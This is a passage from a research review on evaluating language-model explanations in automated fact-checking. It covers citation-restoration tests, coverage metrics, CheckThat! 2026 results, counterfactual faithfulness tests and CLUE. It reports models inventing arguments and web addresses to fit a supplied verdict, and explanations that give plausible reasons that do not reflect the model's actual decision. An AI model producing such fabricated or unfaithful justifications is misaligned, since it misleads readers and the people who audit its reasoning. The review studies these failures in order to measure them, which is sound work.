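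GPT-4.1 gave that rating based on readability, helpfulness and informativeness. GPT-5.2's explanations scored higher, at 94.4. Human judges also compared FaithLens with GPT-4o on 120 examples. They found FaithLens more informative in 47 per cent of cases and less informative in 12 per cent, but slightly less readable overall.

The reward does not require the explanation to be faithful to the document. A novice could reach the right label from an explanation that only stated the label, or from one that made a sound main point but included an invented detail. GPT-4.1's grades on the three qualities would not necessarily show that the detail was invented.

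The ratings also cover only cases where the label was correct, so they don't show what happens when FaithLens explains a wrong label. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) studied this problem in language models generally, by testing whether justifications help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Justifications from existing models did poorly with both human and model readers. Changing their style or expressions of confidence did not help, because the information in them stayed the same.

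### Judges tested on altered answers

Comparing a judge with people is difficult when the people disagree. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, avoided this problem by creating the errors themselves. They took 100 questions with reference answers, had a language model paraphrase each answer, and then altered more and more of its facts in four steps. In one example, the date the Declaration of Independence was adopted changes from 4 July 1776 to 5 August 1776 and then to 1781, and in the last step the colonies gain independence from Spain.

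A reliable judge should lower its score at every step, giving a tau of −1 between step number and score. Six models asked for a score in a single prompt ranged from −0.70 to −0.86. Methods that split the answer into statements and checked each one ranged from −0.94 to −0.96. Llama 3.3 had a tau of −0.86 when it judged alone, but −0.94 when it only split the answers and a small entailment model checked the statements, so the improvement didn't depend on a larger model. This supports Kim and colleagues' finding that judges do better with smaller pieces of text.

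This test does not show that judges have improved since GPT-4 Turbo, because the task was much easier than finding one misleading phrase in a fact-check. The judges could consult a correct reference answer, and the later versions contain several false facts at once. The experiments also date from a 2025 workshop paper, and the models were already old when the extended version appeared.

Checkers still miss many errors in more recent tests. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested their company's checker on LLM-AggreFact, a set of 29,320 statements that people had compared with source documents. The checker's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on supported and unsupported statements, was 79.5 per cent, level with the best published result. Two of the commercial models it combines accepted about 89 per cent of supported statements but caught only about 67 per cent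 of unsupported ones. The 86.4 for FaithLens is not directly comparable, because Si and colleagues used a different score on a cleaned version of the data.

Different judges also give different verdicts. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used three models to check statements in search answers against the videos they cited. GPT-5.2 marked 12 to 19 per cent of the statements as unsupported, depending on the subject, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast marked about 4 to 6.5 per cent. GPT-5.2 classed most of the statements it rejected as exaggerating the source. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), a small specialised checker rejected 28.8 per cent of 2,000 statements generated from Reddit comments, a language model rejected 11.0 per cent, and only 8.7 per cent failed both checks.

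Exaggeration seems especially hard to judge. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) compared the labels of DeepSeek-V4-Flash with those of two doctoral students. Both students agreed with the model on 9 of the 12 statements it had labelled as supported, but on none of the 12 it had labelled as overstated or contradicted. A system that automatically revised statements with these two labels might weaken accurate ones.

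Human ratings are not a fully reliable standard either. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* collected ratings of 100 biomedical fact-checks from two students and two judge models. At least three of the four raters agreed in only 45 per cent of cases on how well the evidence supported the output.

### Error rates of current models

No study of a current model seems to have repeated the count by Kim and colleagues, so it's hard to say how far their figure of 80 per cent has fallen. The closest result is probably from Ghafoor and colleagues, who accepted at least 80 per cent of each model's lines of reasoning about health claims, relying partly on the models' own judgement.

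Results from related tasks suggest that unsupported content has become less common but has not disappeared. The company Vectara publishes a leaderboard of how often models add unsupported content when they summarise an article. According to Hobbs and Hinson, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5 and 19.2 per cent in October 2026. Gemini 4 Argon had a higher rate (12.1 per cent) than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro (7.0 per cent). Summarising one article is simpler than explaining a verdict, which requires the model to connect several pieces of evidence.

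*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) found that the sections GPT-5.4 had read supported more than 92.5 per cent of the statements in its answers to clinical questions, compared with 85.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5. These rates count single statements, whereas Kim and colleagues required a whole explanation to be free of errors. If each statement independently had a 92.5 per cent chance of being supported, all ten statements in a ten-statement explanation would be supported only 46 per cent of the time.

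The 2026 CheckThat! competition came closer to real fact-checking by asking systems to write a full article from a claim, its verdict and the source documents. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Truong and Tian, 2026) reports that the organisers' baseline, GPT-5-mini with a plain prompt, scored 0.240 on citation recall, meaning the cited sources supported only about a quarter of the sentences with citations. An entailment model judged this support, and *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (Hasan, Anik and colleagues, 2026) warns that such models can struggle with long passages and indirect support, so the true share is probably higher.

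## Citations and omissions in explanations by language models

A language model can cite a source for every sentence of an explanation so that readers can check each statement. This helps only if the sources support the sentences that cite them. Checking the citations also won't reveal what the explanation leaves out, since a missing fact has no citation.

### Hiding a citation and restoring it

Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, tested citations by removing them and asking people to put them back. They took 100 claims from PolitiHop and gave a language model each claim with PolitiFact's verdict and a numbered list of evidence passages. The model had to write one paragraph that cited every passage once, with no more than one passage per sentence. The test then has three steps:

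1. The researchers choose a passage at random and delete its number from the explanation. The other numbers stay.
2. An annotator reads the claim, the verdict, the evidence and the explanation, and selects every sentence that should cite the chosen passage. The annotator may also select none.
3. The researchers compare the selection with the sentences that originally had the number and compute an F1 score. Precision here is the share of selected sentences that had the number, and recall is the share of sentences with the number that the annotator selected.

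In one example, a Facebook post used a photograph to support the claim that the typical anglerfish is seven feet long. The second sentence of the model's explanation traces the photograph to a 2012 museum exhibit with an "oversized anglerfish" and cites the passage about the exhibit. The third sentence adds that the fish on display was therefore not typical in size. An annotator who selects only the second sentence gets an F1 score of 1. Selecting both the second and third sentences gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67.

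If the model had put the number after an unrelated sentence, the annotator would probably have selected a different number and scored 0. A citation that people can't restore therefore suggests poor attribution, because a reader who looked up the source would not find what the sentence led them to expect.

This inference can fail. The annotator who also chose the third sentence made no real mistake, since it depends on the same passage. That sentence has no citation number because the prompt allowed only one citation per passage. Two passages with the same information cause a similar problem, because the annotator can't tell which sentence cited which passage.

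Annotators can also easily restore a citation that is wrong. Suppose the explanation had said that the museum displayed a real seven-foot anglerfish. An annotator would readily match this sentence to the passage about the exhibit, even though the passage contradicts it. The test measures whether a sentence can be matched to a source, which is a weaker property than evidence faithfulness.

### People and GPT-4 as annotators

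Xing and colleagues recruited 68 crowd workers and had five of them annotate each explanation. They then had language models do the same task, which made it affordable to test every passage instead of one per claim. They also compared evidence that people selected for PolitiHop with evidence that the writing model selected itself. The table gives the average F1 scores for three writing models, all now old.

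| Annotator | Evidence selected by | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, one passage per claim | people | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| People, one passage per claim | the writing model | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4, one passage per claim | people | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4, one passage per claim | the writing model | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, every passage | people | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
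| GPT-4, every passage | the writing model | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

In every row, GPT-4's explanations had the most recoverable citations. Xing and colleagues still conclude from a best human score of 0.74 that many citations are unfaithful, but GPT-4's annotations suggest a milder interpretation. When it annotated its own explanations, with human-selected evidence and one passage per claim, its average recall was 0.96 and its average precision was 0.59. It nearly always found the sentence that had originally contained the citation number, but it also selected others, such as the third anglerfish sentence. The human annotators had a recall of 0.67, so they often missed the original sentence.

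Language models agreed with people more than entailment models did, and GPT-4 agreed most. The entailment models received each sentence without its context, so a phrase such as "this suggests" had no clear meaning. But the measure of agreement was lenient, because Xing and colleagues pooled the choices of all the human annotators into one set and treated all sentences without the original number as the same choice.

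Human and GPT-4 annotators also produced opposite results on whether human-selected evidence helps. Human annotators found the citations in GPT-4's explanations easier to restore when GPT-4 had selected its own evidence, but with GPT-4 as the annotator, they were easier to restore when humans had selected it. For GPT-4's explanations, this reversal comes from the change of annotator, because GPT-4's results put human-selected evidence seven points ahead whether it tested one passage per claim or all of them. Xing and colleagues instead attribute the reversal to testing every passage. That explanation fits GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 better, since testing every passage increased the lead of human-selected evidence for those models.

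In the paper, only 31 per cent of GPT-4's explanations were "fully attributed" with human-selected evidence, and 9 per cent with evidence it selected itself. To qualify, an explanation needed an F1 score of at least 0.6 on every passage, so it could fail because the annotator selected two extra sentences for a single passage. GPT-4 selected about 5.1 passages per claim, compared with 3.2 for people, so explanations using its selections had more chances to fail. If every passage had the same independent chance of passing, the extra passages alone would lower the rate from 31 per cent to about 15. For the same explanations with human-selected evidence, the rate also varied with the annotator, from 19 per cent with Mistral to 66 per cent with GPT-3.5.

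### Correct citations without the decisive fact

When a model selects its own evidence, it may omit passages that people would select, and citation recovery cannot detect this. On average, GPT-4's selection contained only 75 per cent of the passages that people had selected. The test masks citations in the explanation, but an explanation cannot cite a passage that was left out of the selection, so the omission does not lower the score.

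The anglerfish claim shows how much this can matter. The evidence includes these three facts, here in shortened form:

1. The photograph shows a girl reaching towards what appears to be a very large anglerfish in a museum.
2. The photograph comes from a 2012 exhibit at the Australian Museum.
3. The fish in the photograph is a plaster model.

Suppose a model selects only the first two and writes:

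> False. The photograph shows a girl reaching towards what appears to be a very large anglerfish (passage 1). It comes from a 2012 exhibit at the Australian Museum (passage 2).

Both citations are correct, and any careful annotator could restore them. But the explanation gives no reason for its verdict, and a reader could take it as evidence that anglerfish grow that large.

### Automatic measures of omission

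Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, compared three ways to find such gaps. By "comprehensiveness" they mean coverage, and their score has nothing to do with ERASER's deletion test. Each method compares a text with a set of sources and produces one list of relevant facts that the text covers and another of those it omits. The score is

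coverage = facts covered / (facts covered + facts omitted)

The anglerfish explanation covers two of three facts, so it scores 0.67. An explanation that stated only that the fish is a plaster model would refute the claim much better but score 0.33, because every fact that passes the relevance filter counts equally. The list of omitted facts is therefore more useful to an editor than the score.

The three methods all use a language model, but divide the work differently:

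- The statement method splits the text and the sources into single statements and discards irrelevant ones from the sources. It then checks pairs of statements for entailment. A source statement counts as covered if a statement in the text entails it, directly or through a chain of other statements.
- The question method generates questions from the text and the sources, answers each question from each of them, and compares the answers. It can find an omission when a source answers a question and the text does not.
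- The direct method gives the model the original question, the sources and the text in one prompt and has it list the covered and omitted facts.

The statement method needs many judgements because it compares statements in the evidence with one another as well as with those in the explanation. For 10 statements in the explanation and 40 in the evidence, it needs 2 × 10 × 40 + 40 × 39 = 2,360 judgements.

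Dejl and colleagues tested the methods with five open models on two datasets in which the sources contradict each other. In one example, one passage states that Microsoft Office 2013 runs on Windows Server 2022 and another denies it. An answer that gives only the first claim should score above 0 and below 1, because it covers one side. Averaged over both datasets, the best version of the direct method produced scores that met such expectations 85 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the best version of the question method. The statement method did worse than both with every model.

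The researchers also checked the lists of facts by hand for 50 examples. The direct method's lists were entirely correct in 88 per cent of cases, the question method's in 66 per cent and the statement method's in 48 per cent. The statement method often misclassified facts, probably because it compared statements without their context. The question method tended to miss facts or count them twice. In the Office example, it also included the irrelevant question of whether the program runs on Windows 11. The question method's accuracy varied less between language models than the direct method's, so it may be the safer choice for someone who can't test several models.

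Scores from different methods are not comparable. When gpt-oss-120b answered 500 questions from Reddit using three web pages for each, its answers scored 0.83 on the direct method and 0.71 on the question method. Dejl and colleagues think the question method gives lower scores because it divides the sources into more facts.

They did not test the methods on fact-checks, where the choice of sources would cause extra problems. The methods assume that the sources are reliable, but a fact-checker's sources often include the false post itself, and an explanation could lose points for omitting the post's false statements. The sources may also lack an important fact. None of the six passages that Xing and colleagues print about the anglerfish photograph gives the length of a real anglerfish, so an explanation could get full marks against those passages without telling readers that length.

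### Whole articles at CheckThat! 2026

Both problems grow with length, and both appear in the full articles that systems write for the 2026 CheckThat! competition. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes article writing as a new final step in the lab's fact-checking pipeline. The organisers supply the fact-checkers' verdict and sources, so the systems don't search for evidence or reach a verdict themselves. The test set has 1,158 claims with an average of 7.8 sources each. The journalists' own articles average about 2,100 words, according to Hasan and colleagues.

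The ranking uses the average of four scores between 0 and 1:

- For entailment, the scorer divides the generated article and the journalist's article into blocks of three sentences. An entailment model finds the best match for each block in the other article, and the score averages the results in both directions.
- Citation recall is the share of cited sentences that their sources, taken together, support.
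- Citation precision also requires that each cited source be necessary for that support.
- Evidence coverage is the share of the supplied sources that the article cites at least once.

The web page for CheckThat! Lab's *Task 3* defines evidence coverage as the share of evidence "correctly cited". In practice, a citation counts whether or not the source supports the sentence. An article on the anglerfish could cite a passage about a plaster model only to show that a photograph exists, and receive a full coverage score.

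The DS@GT system of Truong and Tian uses Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to write articles. It first discards sources that are empty or that seem to contain only text such as menus and cookie notices, which it identifies by its low similarity to the claim. The similarity model processes only the first 256 tokens of each source, so the system could discard a long report whose relevant passages come later. From the remaining sources, it selects the sentences most similar to the claim and keeps at least one per source. The language model then writes the article from these sentences and the original verdict, an approach that Truong and Tian call "verdict anchoring".

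Afterwards, a set of rules repairs badly formatted citations and adds new ones. One added sentence begins "The following sources were consulted but could not be accessed" and lists all the discarded sources. This sentence raises evidence coverage even though the language model never received those sources, and it is false for any page that the system read and then discarded. Truong and Tian acknowledge that they designed it to improve the score and that it doesn't reflect any real use of the sources.

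Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at CheckThat! 2026*, give the results for all 11 teams. These are four of them and the organisers' baseline:

| System | Entailment | Citation precision | Citation recall | Evidence coverage | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider (1st) | 0.278 | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.563 | 0.546 |
| UTS (2nd) | 0.341 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.996 | 0.484 |
| DS@GT (3rd) | 0.295 | 0.240 | 0.276 | 0.902 | 0.428 |
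| SourceMinds (8th) | 0.245 | 0.337 | 0.339 | 0.394 | 0.329 |
| Baseline (GPT-5-mini) | 0.298 | 0.223 | 0.240 | 0.329 | 0.272 |

About 90% of DS@GT's lead over the baseline comes from evidence coverage, and the list of discarded sources accounts for an unknown part of that 90%.

### What the scores rewarded

The UTS system came second without using a language model to write anything. Galat and Rizoiu filled a template with one sentence per source. Each consisted of "According to", the name of the website and a sentence copied from the page. They copied the first usable sentence unless a small language model judged that the page did not support it, in which case they tried the next one. In small trials, articles written by larger language models scored lower than those made with the template.

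Galat and Rizoiu also tried choosing the sentences most relevant to the claim, but the judge accepted fewer of these than of opening sentences. The scoring thus favoured correctly citing almost anything over citing the fact that matters. For the anglerfish, a system might score higher by quoting the opening of a newspaper article than the article's description of how the museum built the model. Galat and Rizoiu acknowledge that their template doesn't produce the prose that journalism needs.

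UTS copied its sentences from the sources it cited, yet the official scorer accepted only 30 per cent of them. Some source files may have contained no usable text, but the judge, Llama 3.2 with only 1 billion parameters, also tended to reject accurately copied sentences if they contained hedges or reported speech. Citation recall is therefore a poor estimate of how many sentences the sources supported.

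Outsider's citation scores were more than double those of UTS, but it cited only 56 per cent of the sources. Galat and Rizoiu suspect that it dropped citations the judge would have rejected, though they did not test this. Dropping such citations would raise the scores, but it could also remove the source that settles the claim.

Entailment scores were low for every team, between 0.221 and 0.364. Truong and Tian, and Hasan and colleagues, conclude that the systems failed to reproduce the journalists' reasoning. Length probably also lowered the score of SourceMinds, Hasan and colleagues' system. They asked it for articles of 250 to 450 words, so much of a typical reference article could have no counterpart in them. Galat and Rizoiu add that the entailment model responds to journalistic phrasing as well as content.

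*Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025), which introduced the task, provides better evidence of weak reasoning. It presents QRAFT, a system in which language models plan, write and edit an article. Professional fact-checkers reviewed its articles on 12 climate claims. One article gave the amount of carbon dioxide that fossil fuels release, but didn't explain how this related to the claim that the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is mostly natural. Checking only which facts the article covered would miss this omission.

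Citing more sources did not seem to improve how well the articles presented evidence. On the study's main test set, QRAFT cited over 90 per cent of the available sources, while GPT-4o-mini with a simple prompt cited about 30 per cent. But on the 12 climate claims, the fact-checkers rated QRAFT's presentation of evidence at 3.45 out of 5 and GPT-4o-mini's at 3.62, a difference that could easily be chance with so few claims. Articles by human experts scored 4.79.

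### An account of the decision or a defence of it

In a verdict-anchored system, the model that writes the article does not decide the verdict, so the article cannot explain a decision by the model. It could still accurately explain the journalists' decision, but the model receives only their rating and their sources. It therefore has to infer their reasons and may infer different ones.

Truong and Tian expected that giving the model the verdict would bring its article's logic closer to the journalists'. On 200 development claims, replacing a plain prompt with the verdict-anchored one raised entailment only from 0.298 to 0.311, but it raised citation recall from 0.138 to 0.304. They suggest that a model that doesn't have to work out a conclusion can concentrate on its citations. They don't report whether both prompts contained the same citation instructions, so the verdict may not explain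 all of the increase in recall.

The approach is most dangerous when the verdict is wrong. For Eric Johnson's oil-spill claim, a model given the research dataset's mistaken label, Half-True, could write an article emphasising the record blowout of 1969. A model given PolitiFact's actual rating, False, could emphasise the two blowouts of 1970 instead. Both articles could cite the petroleum report correctly, so their citations would not show which verdict was right. One fact-checker interviewed for *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* had even seen models invent arguments and web addresses to fit a verdict.

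Hasan and colleagues tried to guard against this by treating the verdict as a strong assumption that the evidence may contradict. SourceMinds first makes a plan with a field for caveats, and they instruct its writing model to explain any conflict between the evidence and the verdict instead of rationalising the verdict. The precaution is sensible, but they don't report how often the model recorded a conflict or whether the conflicts were real. The competition also gives teams little reason to take it, since an article that disputes the verdict will probably match the journalist's article less well.

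A newsroom that has already investigated a claim may want a draft that argues for its verdict. The risk is greater in a fully automatic system, where another model supplies the verdict and the article can make a wrong verdict look well sourced. Developers could measure this risk by giving the writing model the same evidence twice, with opposite verdicts. If both articles were equally well cited and persuasive, neither would be a good reason to trust its verdict. Neither the DS@GT nor the SourceMinds team reports such a test.

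## Testing whether a written explanation reflects the model's decision

Deletion tests work on highlights because the highlighted words are part of the input. They do not work on a written explanation, because the model generates it, often in words that appear in neither the claim nor the evidence, and a tester has nothing to delete. Checking the explanation against its sources does not show whether it reflects the model's decision either, since a model can describe the evidence accurately even if it reached its verdict some other way.

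In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) proposed two tests of whether a written explanation reflects the model's decision. The first changes the input and checks whether the explanation reflects the change. The second turns the explanation into an input.

### Inserting words that change the verdict

The first test is counterfactual. Suppose the evidence is a newspaper sentence, "The council closed Mill Bridge in March 2019 after an inspector found cracks", and a model judges that it supports the claim "The council closed Mill Bridge in 2019". A tester inserts one word, making the claim "The council hastily closed Mill Bridge in 2019", and the verdict changes to "not enough information". Nothing else in the input changed, so "hastily" caused the new verdict, directly or indirectly. The tester then looks for that word in the explanation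 of the new verdict. If the tester inserts several words, the explanation passes if it contains at least one of them.

Here are four explanations the model might give:

| Explanation of the new verdict | Contains "hastily" | Identifies the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence does not show whether the bridge reopened. | no | no |
| Nothing in the evidence shows that the council acted hastily. | yes | yes |
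| Nothing in the evidence shows that the council rushed. | no | yes |
| There is not enough evidence that the council hastily closed Mill Bridge in 2019. | yes | no |

The first explanation is true and sounds sensible, but it omits what changed the verdict, which is the failure the test is meant to catch. The third fails only because the automatic check requires the exact word. Atanasova and colleagues read 800 explanations to see how often this happened and found no paraphrases of the inserted words. The fourth is a harder problem because an explanation can pass just by repeating the claim, as GPT-4 often did with health claims.

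To find words that change a prediction, the researchers trained T5, a small language model, to fill gaps in a text so that the text fits a given label. They gave it a label other than the predicted one and had it try four insertions at each of four random positions. They also tried inserting random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. The table combines results from both methods, and its ranges cover four ways of producing the prediction and the explanation.

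| Dataset | Task | Prediction changed | Inserted words missing, of all cases | Inserted words missing, of changed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Textual entailment | 61–67% | 31–37% | 49–58% |
| CoS-E | Commonsense questions | 57–67% | 49–59% | 82–88% |
| ComVE | Finding the sentence that defies common sense | 58–63% | 43–52% | 74–84% |

None of these datasets is about fact-checking. Textual entailment comes closest, and it had the lowest failure rates.

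The highest failure rate was 59 per cent, but only about 8 per cent of that system's explanations passed the test. In the other 33 per cent of cases, no insertion changed the prediction, so there was nothing to check. The failure rate also depends on how hard the tester searches, since trying more insertions can uncover more failures. The system writes its explanation first and passes it to a second model, which uses it in making the prediction, but this did not ensure that the explanation included the inserted word that changed the prediction.

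One e-SNLI example has a premise about two women at a bar and the hypothesis "Three women are at a bar". The model correctly labels this a contradiction. When the tester inserts "together" into the hypothesis, the label changes to entailment and the explanation becomes "Two women are three women." Other insertions produce less natural sentences, such as "Nobody ardently hates paying taxes", and a model's reaction to odd text may reveal little about its ordinary behaviour. An insertion might also make the model rely on different words that were already in the input. Atanasova and colleagues expect this to be rare but leave it for later work.

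### Rebuilding the input from the explanation

The second test checks whether the stated reasons are enough to produce the model's prediction. A tester builds a new input from the explanation and runs the model on it. If the prediction changes, the tester counts the explanation as unfaithful.

This kind of test is easiest on ComVE, where the model has to pick which of two sentences defies common sense. Given "Giraffes have long necks" and "Monkeys have long necks", one model correctly picked the second and explained that "Monkeys have short necks". The tester then replaced the sentence about giraffes with this explanation. This time the model picked its own explanation as the absurd sentence, explaining that "Monkeys have long necks".

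Most e-SNLI explanations follow a few patterns, such as "X is the same as Y", so the researchers took X as the new premise and Y as the new hypothesis. This produced usable inputs for only 39 to 45 per cent of cases, and the prediction changed, which counted as a failure, in roughly a fifth of those. As a share of all cases, failures made up 7.7 to 9.7 per cent in the paper's table, although its text gives a maximum of 14 per cent. On ComVE, where every explanation was usable, the failure rate was 23 to 40 per cent. CoS-E explanations were too varied for hand-written rules.

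A test for fact-checking could replace the evidence with the explanation and check whether the model still gives the same verdict. But the explanation "The claim is false" might pass without giving any reason, and a good explanation could fail because it leaves out background that the original evidence supplied.

### Do these tests measure faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests meant to measure an explanation's faithfulness measure self-consistency instead. The tests compare one output with another, whereas faithfulness concerns the process that produced them. A model might use different internal computations for its verdict and its explanation, and the two could still agree. Parcalabescu and Frank consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

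To show how much the choice of test matters, they ran several on the same 11 language models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. These are the percentages of e-SNLI examples that passed for two of the models:

| Test | What the tester changes | Llama 2 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | Inserts words into the input | 65 | 58 |
| Biasing features | Suggests an answer in the question | 1 | 100 |
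| Early answering | Cuts the written reasoning short | 53 | 0 |
| Adding mistakes | Puts an error into the reasoning | 58 | 0 |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the reasoning with dots | 57 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the start of the reasoning | 47 | 100 |

GPT-2 usually gave the same answer when its question or reasoning was changed, so it scored 100 on tests that count an unchanged answer as a pass and 0 on tests where the answer should change. We can learn little about its explanations from either score. The first test concerns explanations written after the answer, while the other five concern reasoning written before it, so the disagreement between tests is less serious than it seems.

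Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values to estimate how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation. It then computes the cosine similarity of the two sets of contributions, which is 1 if their proportions match and 0 if they are unrelated. For example, if "1969", "1970" and "major" contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to a verdict but 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to its explanation, the similarity is about 0.46, because the explanation depends mainly on a word that had little effect on the verdict. For explanations written after the answer on e-SNLI, the models' averages lay between −0.11 and 0.18. CC-SHAP comes closer to measuring how a model uses its input, but Parcalabescu and Frank say it too measures only self-consistency.

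Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper, go further and argue that existing tests do not suit language models' explanations of themselves. They give three reasons:

- A language model can give different answers and explanations when someone runs the same input twice, so a single run proves little.
- Trivial changes, such as removing a comma, can alter a prediction. A new verdict after an insertion may therefore have little to do with the meaning of the inserted word.
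- A model may ignore the input and answer from memory, or react to an edited text because it looks artificial.

Defenders of the tests can answer much of this criticism well. If a faithful explanation must be self-consistent, then failing a test is evidence against an explanation, even though passing proves little. Atanasova and colleagues claim no more than that, and warn that a model with perfect results could still give unfaithful explanations. It is therefore easier to justify using the tests to find unfaithful explanations than to certify faithful ones.

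Testers can handle random variation by repeating each run or by measuring shifts in the model's probabilities instead of waiting for the verdict to change. A model that answers from memory is mainly a problem for deletion tests, since the counterfactual test counts a failure only when the input demonstrably affected the prediction. If a trivial word or a comma changes a verdict, an explanation that offers a respectable reason instead is misleading. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept similar reasoning themselves when they write that an explanation does not reflect the real basis of a decision if masking the words it credits changes nothing.

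The objection about artificial text is harder to answer. If inserting "ardently" changes the prediction of a model that would handle ordinary sentences well, the test exposes a real dependence on that word, but one that may never matter in use. More natural insertions would help address this objection.

### CLUE and the sources of uncertainty

Few studies have applied such tests to fact-checking. The most direct case is CLUE, which *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* introduced in 2025 and which appeared at the ACL conference in 2026. CLUE explains why a model is unsure of its verdict by pointing to agreements and conflicts in the claim and evidence. Eric Johnson's oil-spill claim would be a good candidate, because one source called the 1969 spill the last "significant" one, while the petroleum report listed two large blowouts in 1970. A user who learns of this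 conflict knows what to check next, and could not work that out from a confidence score of 60 per cent.

CLUE first measures uncertainty by entropy. If the model gives the labels "supports", "refutes" and "neutral" the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the entropy is

u = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃)

With natural logarithms, label probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.39. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three equally likely labels.

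The next step finds related phrases in the claim and two evidence passages. CLUE selects the attention head in the model's last layer that matters most to the answer and takes its attention weights between words in different texts. It links the words in a network, using these weights as the connection strengths, and finds tightly connected groups with a standard algorithm. Neighbouring words in a group form a phrase, and CLUE scores the importance of each pair of phrases by its average weight. GPT-4o then labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.

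The basic version puts the three most important pairs into a prompt and instructs the model to give its verdict and explain how the pairs affect its confidence. The second version uses the same prompt but also steers the model's attention while it writes. In 100 attention heads, it multiplies the weight on every word outside the chosen phrases by 0.01, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. This would raise the chosen phrases' share of a head's attention from 20 per cent to about 96 per cent, for example. The researchers chose these heads by switching heads off one at a time and measuring the change in entropy.

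The test of CLUE used 600 cases from HealthVer, a set of health claims, and 600 from DRUID, which is closer to everyday fact-checking. The baseline prompted the same model to find the three most influential agreements or conflicts itself.

### Faithfulness to uncertainty

To measure faithfulness, the researchers adapted the counterfactual test. They inserted 12 random adjectives or adverbs into each case, one at a time, and recorded how much the entropy changed and whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word. If "hastily" raises the entropy of the bridge claim from 0.39 to 1.08 while "local" changes it by only 0.02, a faithful explanation of the uncertainty should be more likely to mention "hastily" than "local".

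The score, called Entropy-CCT, is the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the word:

r = (average shift if mentioned − average shift if not) / standard deviation × √(q(1 − q))

where q is the share of insertions that the explanations mention. A positive score means that they tend to mention the words with larger effects.

| Model and dataset | Baseline | CLUE | CLUE with steering |
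|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| OLMo-2-13B, HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Gemma-2-9B, HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo-2-13B, DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma-2-9B, DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

CLUE improved on the baseline every time, and steering always improved the scores further. The baseline's explanations tended to mention the words that mattered least to the model's uncertainty, so the improvement is useful even though the final scores are low.

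The size of the effect is hard to judge. The researchers interpret each 0.01 of the score as one percentage point in the chance of mentioning an influential word, but this works only if the groups they compare are about equal in size. Under the formula, a score of 0.102 means that the average shifts for mentioned and unmentioned words differ by a fifth of a standard deviation if explanations mention half the inserted words, or by nearly half a standard deviation if they mention 5 per cent. Four of the six scores with steering were statistically significant, but the calculation probably overstates the certainty because it treats all 7,200 insertions in a dataset as independent, even though each case supplied 12 of them.

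Entropy can also stay the same when the verdict changes. If the probability of "supports" falls from 0.90 to 0.05 while that of "refutes" rises from 0.05 to 0.90, entropy remains 0.39. An earlier version of the test by Siegel and colleagues, which adds up the sizes of the changes in the probabilities and halves the total, would give a shift of 0.85. Entropy is suitable for testing an explanation of uncertainty, but a good score does not show that CLUE explains the verdict faithfully.

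The choice of model may matter more than CLUE. With a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the ordinary prompt scored 0.12 on HealthVer, better than CLUE scored with any of the three models in the table. CLUE raised the reasoning model's score to 0.16, or 0.18 with steering.

Some errors come from incomplete phrases. Of the 150 pairs the researchers inspected from HealthVer, 35 contained one, such as "D" instead of "vitamin D". GPT-4o labelled 129 of the pairs correctly, and the explanations mentioned 13 of the 21 it mislabelled. Even with steering, the explanations covered between 15 and 44 per cent of the supplied pairs, depending on the model and dataset.

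### How people rated CLUE

Twelve participants ranked explanations that Qwen wrote for 40 claims. For each claim, they compared one explanation from the baseline and one from each version of CLUE. A lower average rank is better.

| Criterion | Baseline ranked first | Either CLUE version ranked first | Average rank: baseline | Average rank: CLUE | Average rank: with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
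| Helpfulness | 28.1% | 73.0% | 2.03 | 1.89 | 1.87 |
| Consistency | 29.0% | 72.1% | 1.88 | 1.78 | 1.82 |
| Non-redundancy | 25.2% | 76.2% | 2.05 | 1.91 | 1.83 |
| Coverage | 27.5% | 72.2% | 1.97 | 1.78 | 1.76 |
| Overall quality | 32.5% | 67.8% | 1.97 | 1.91 | 1.93 |

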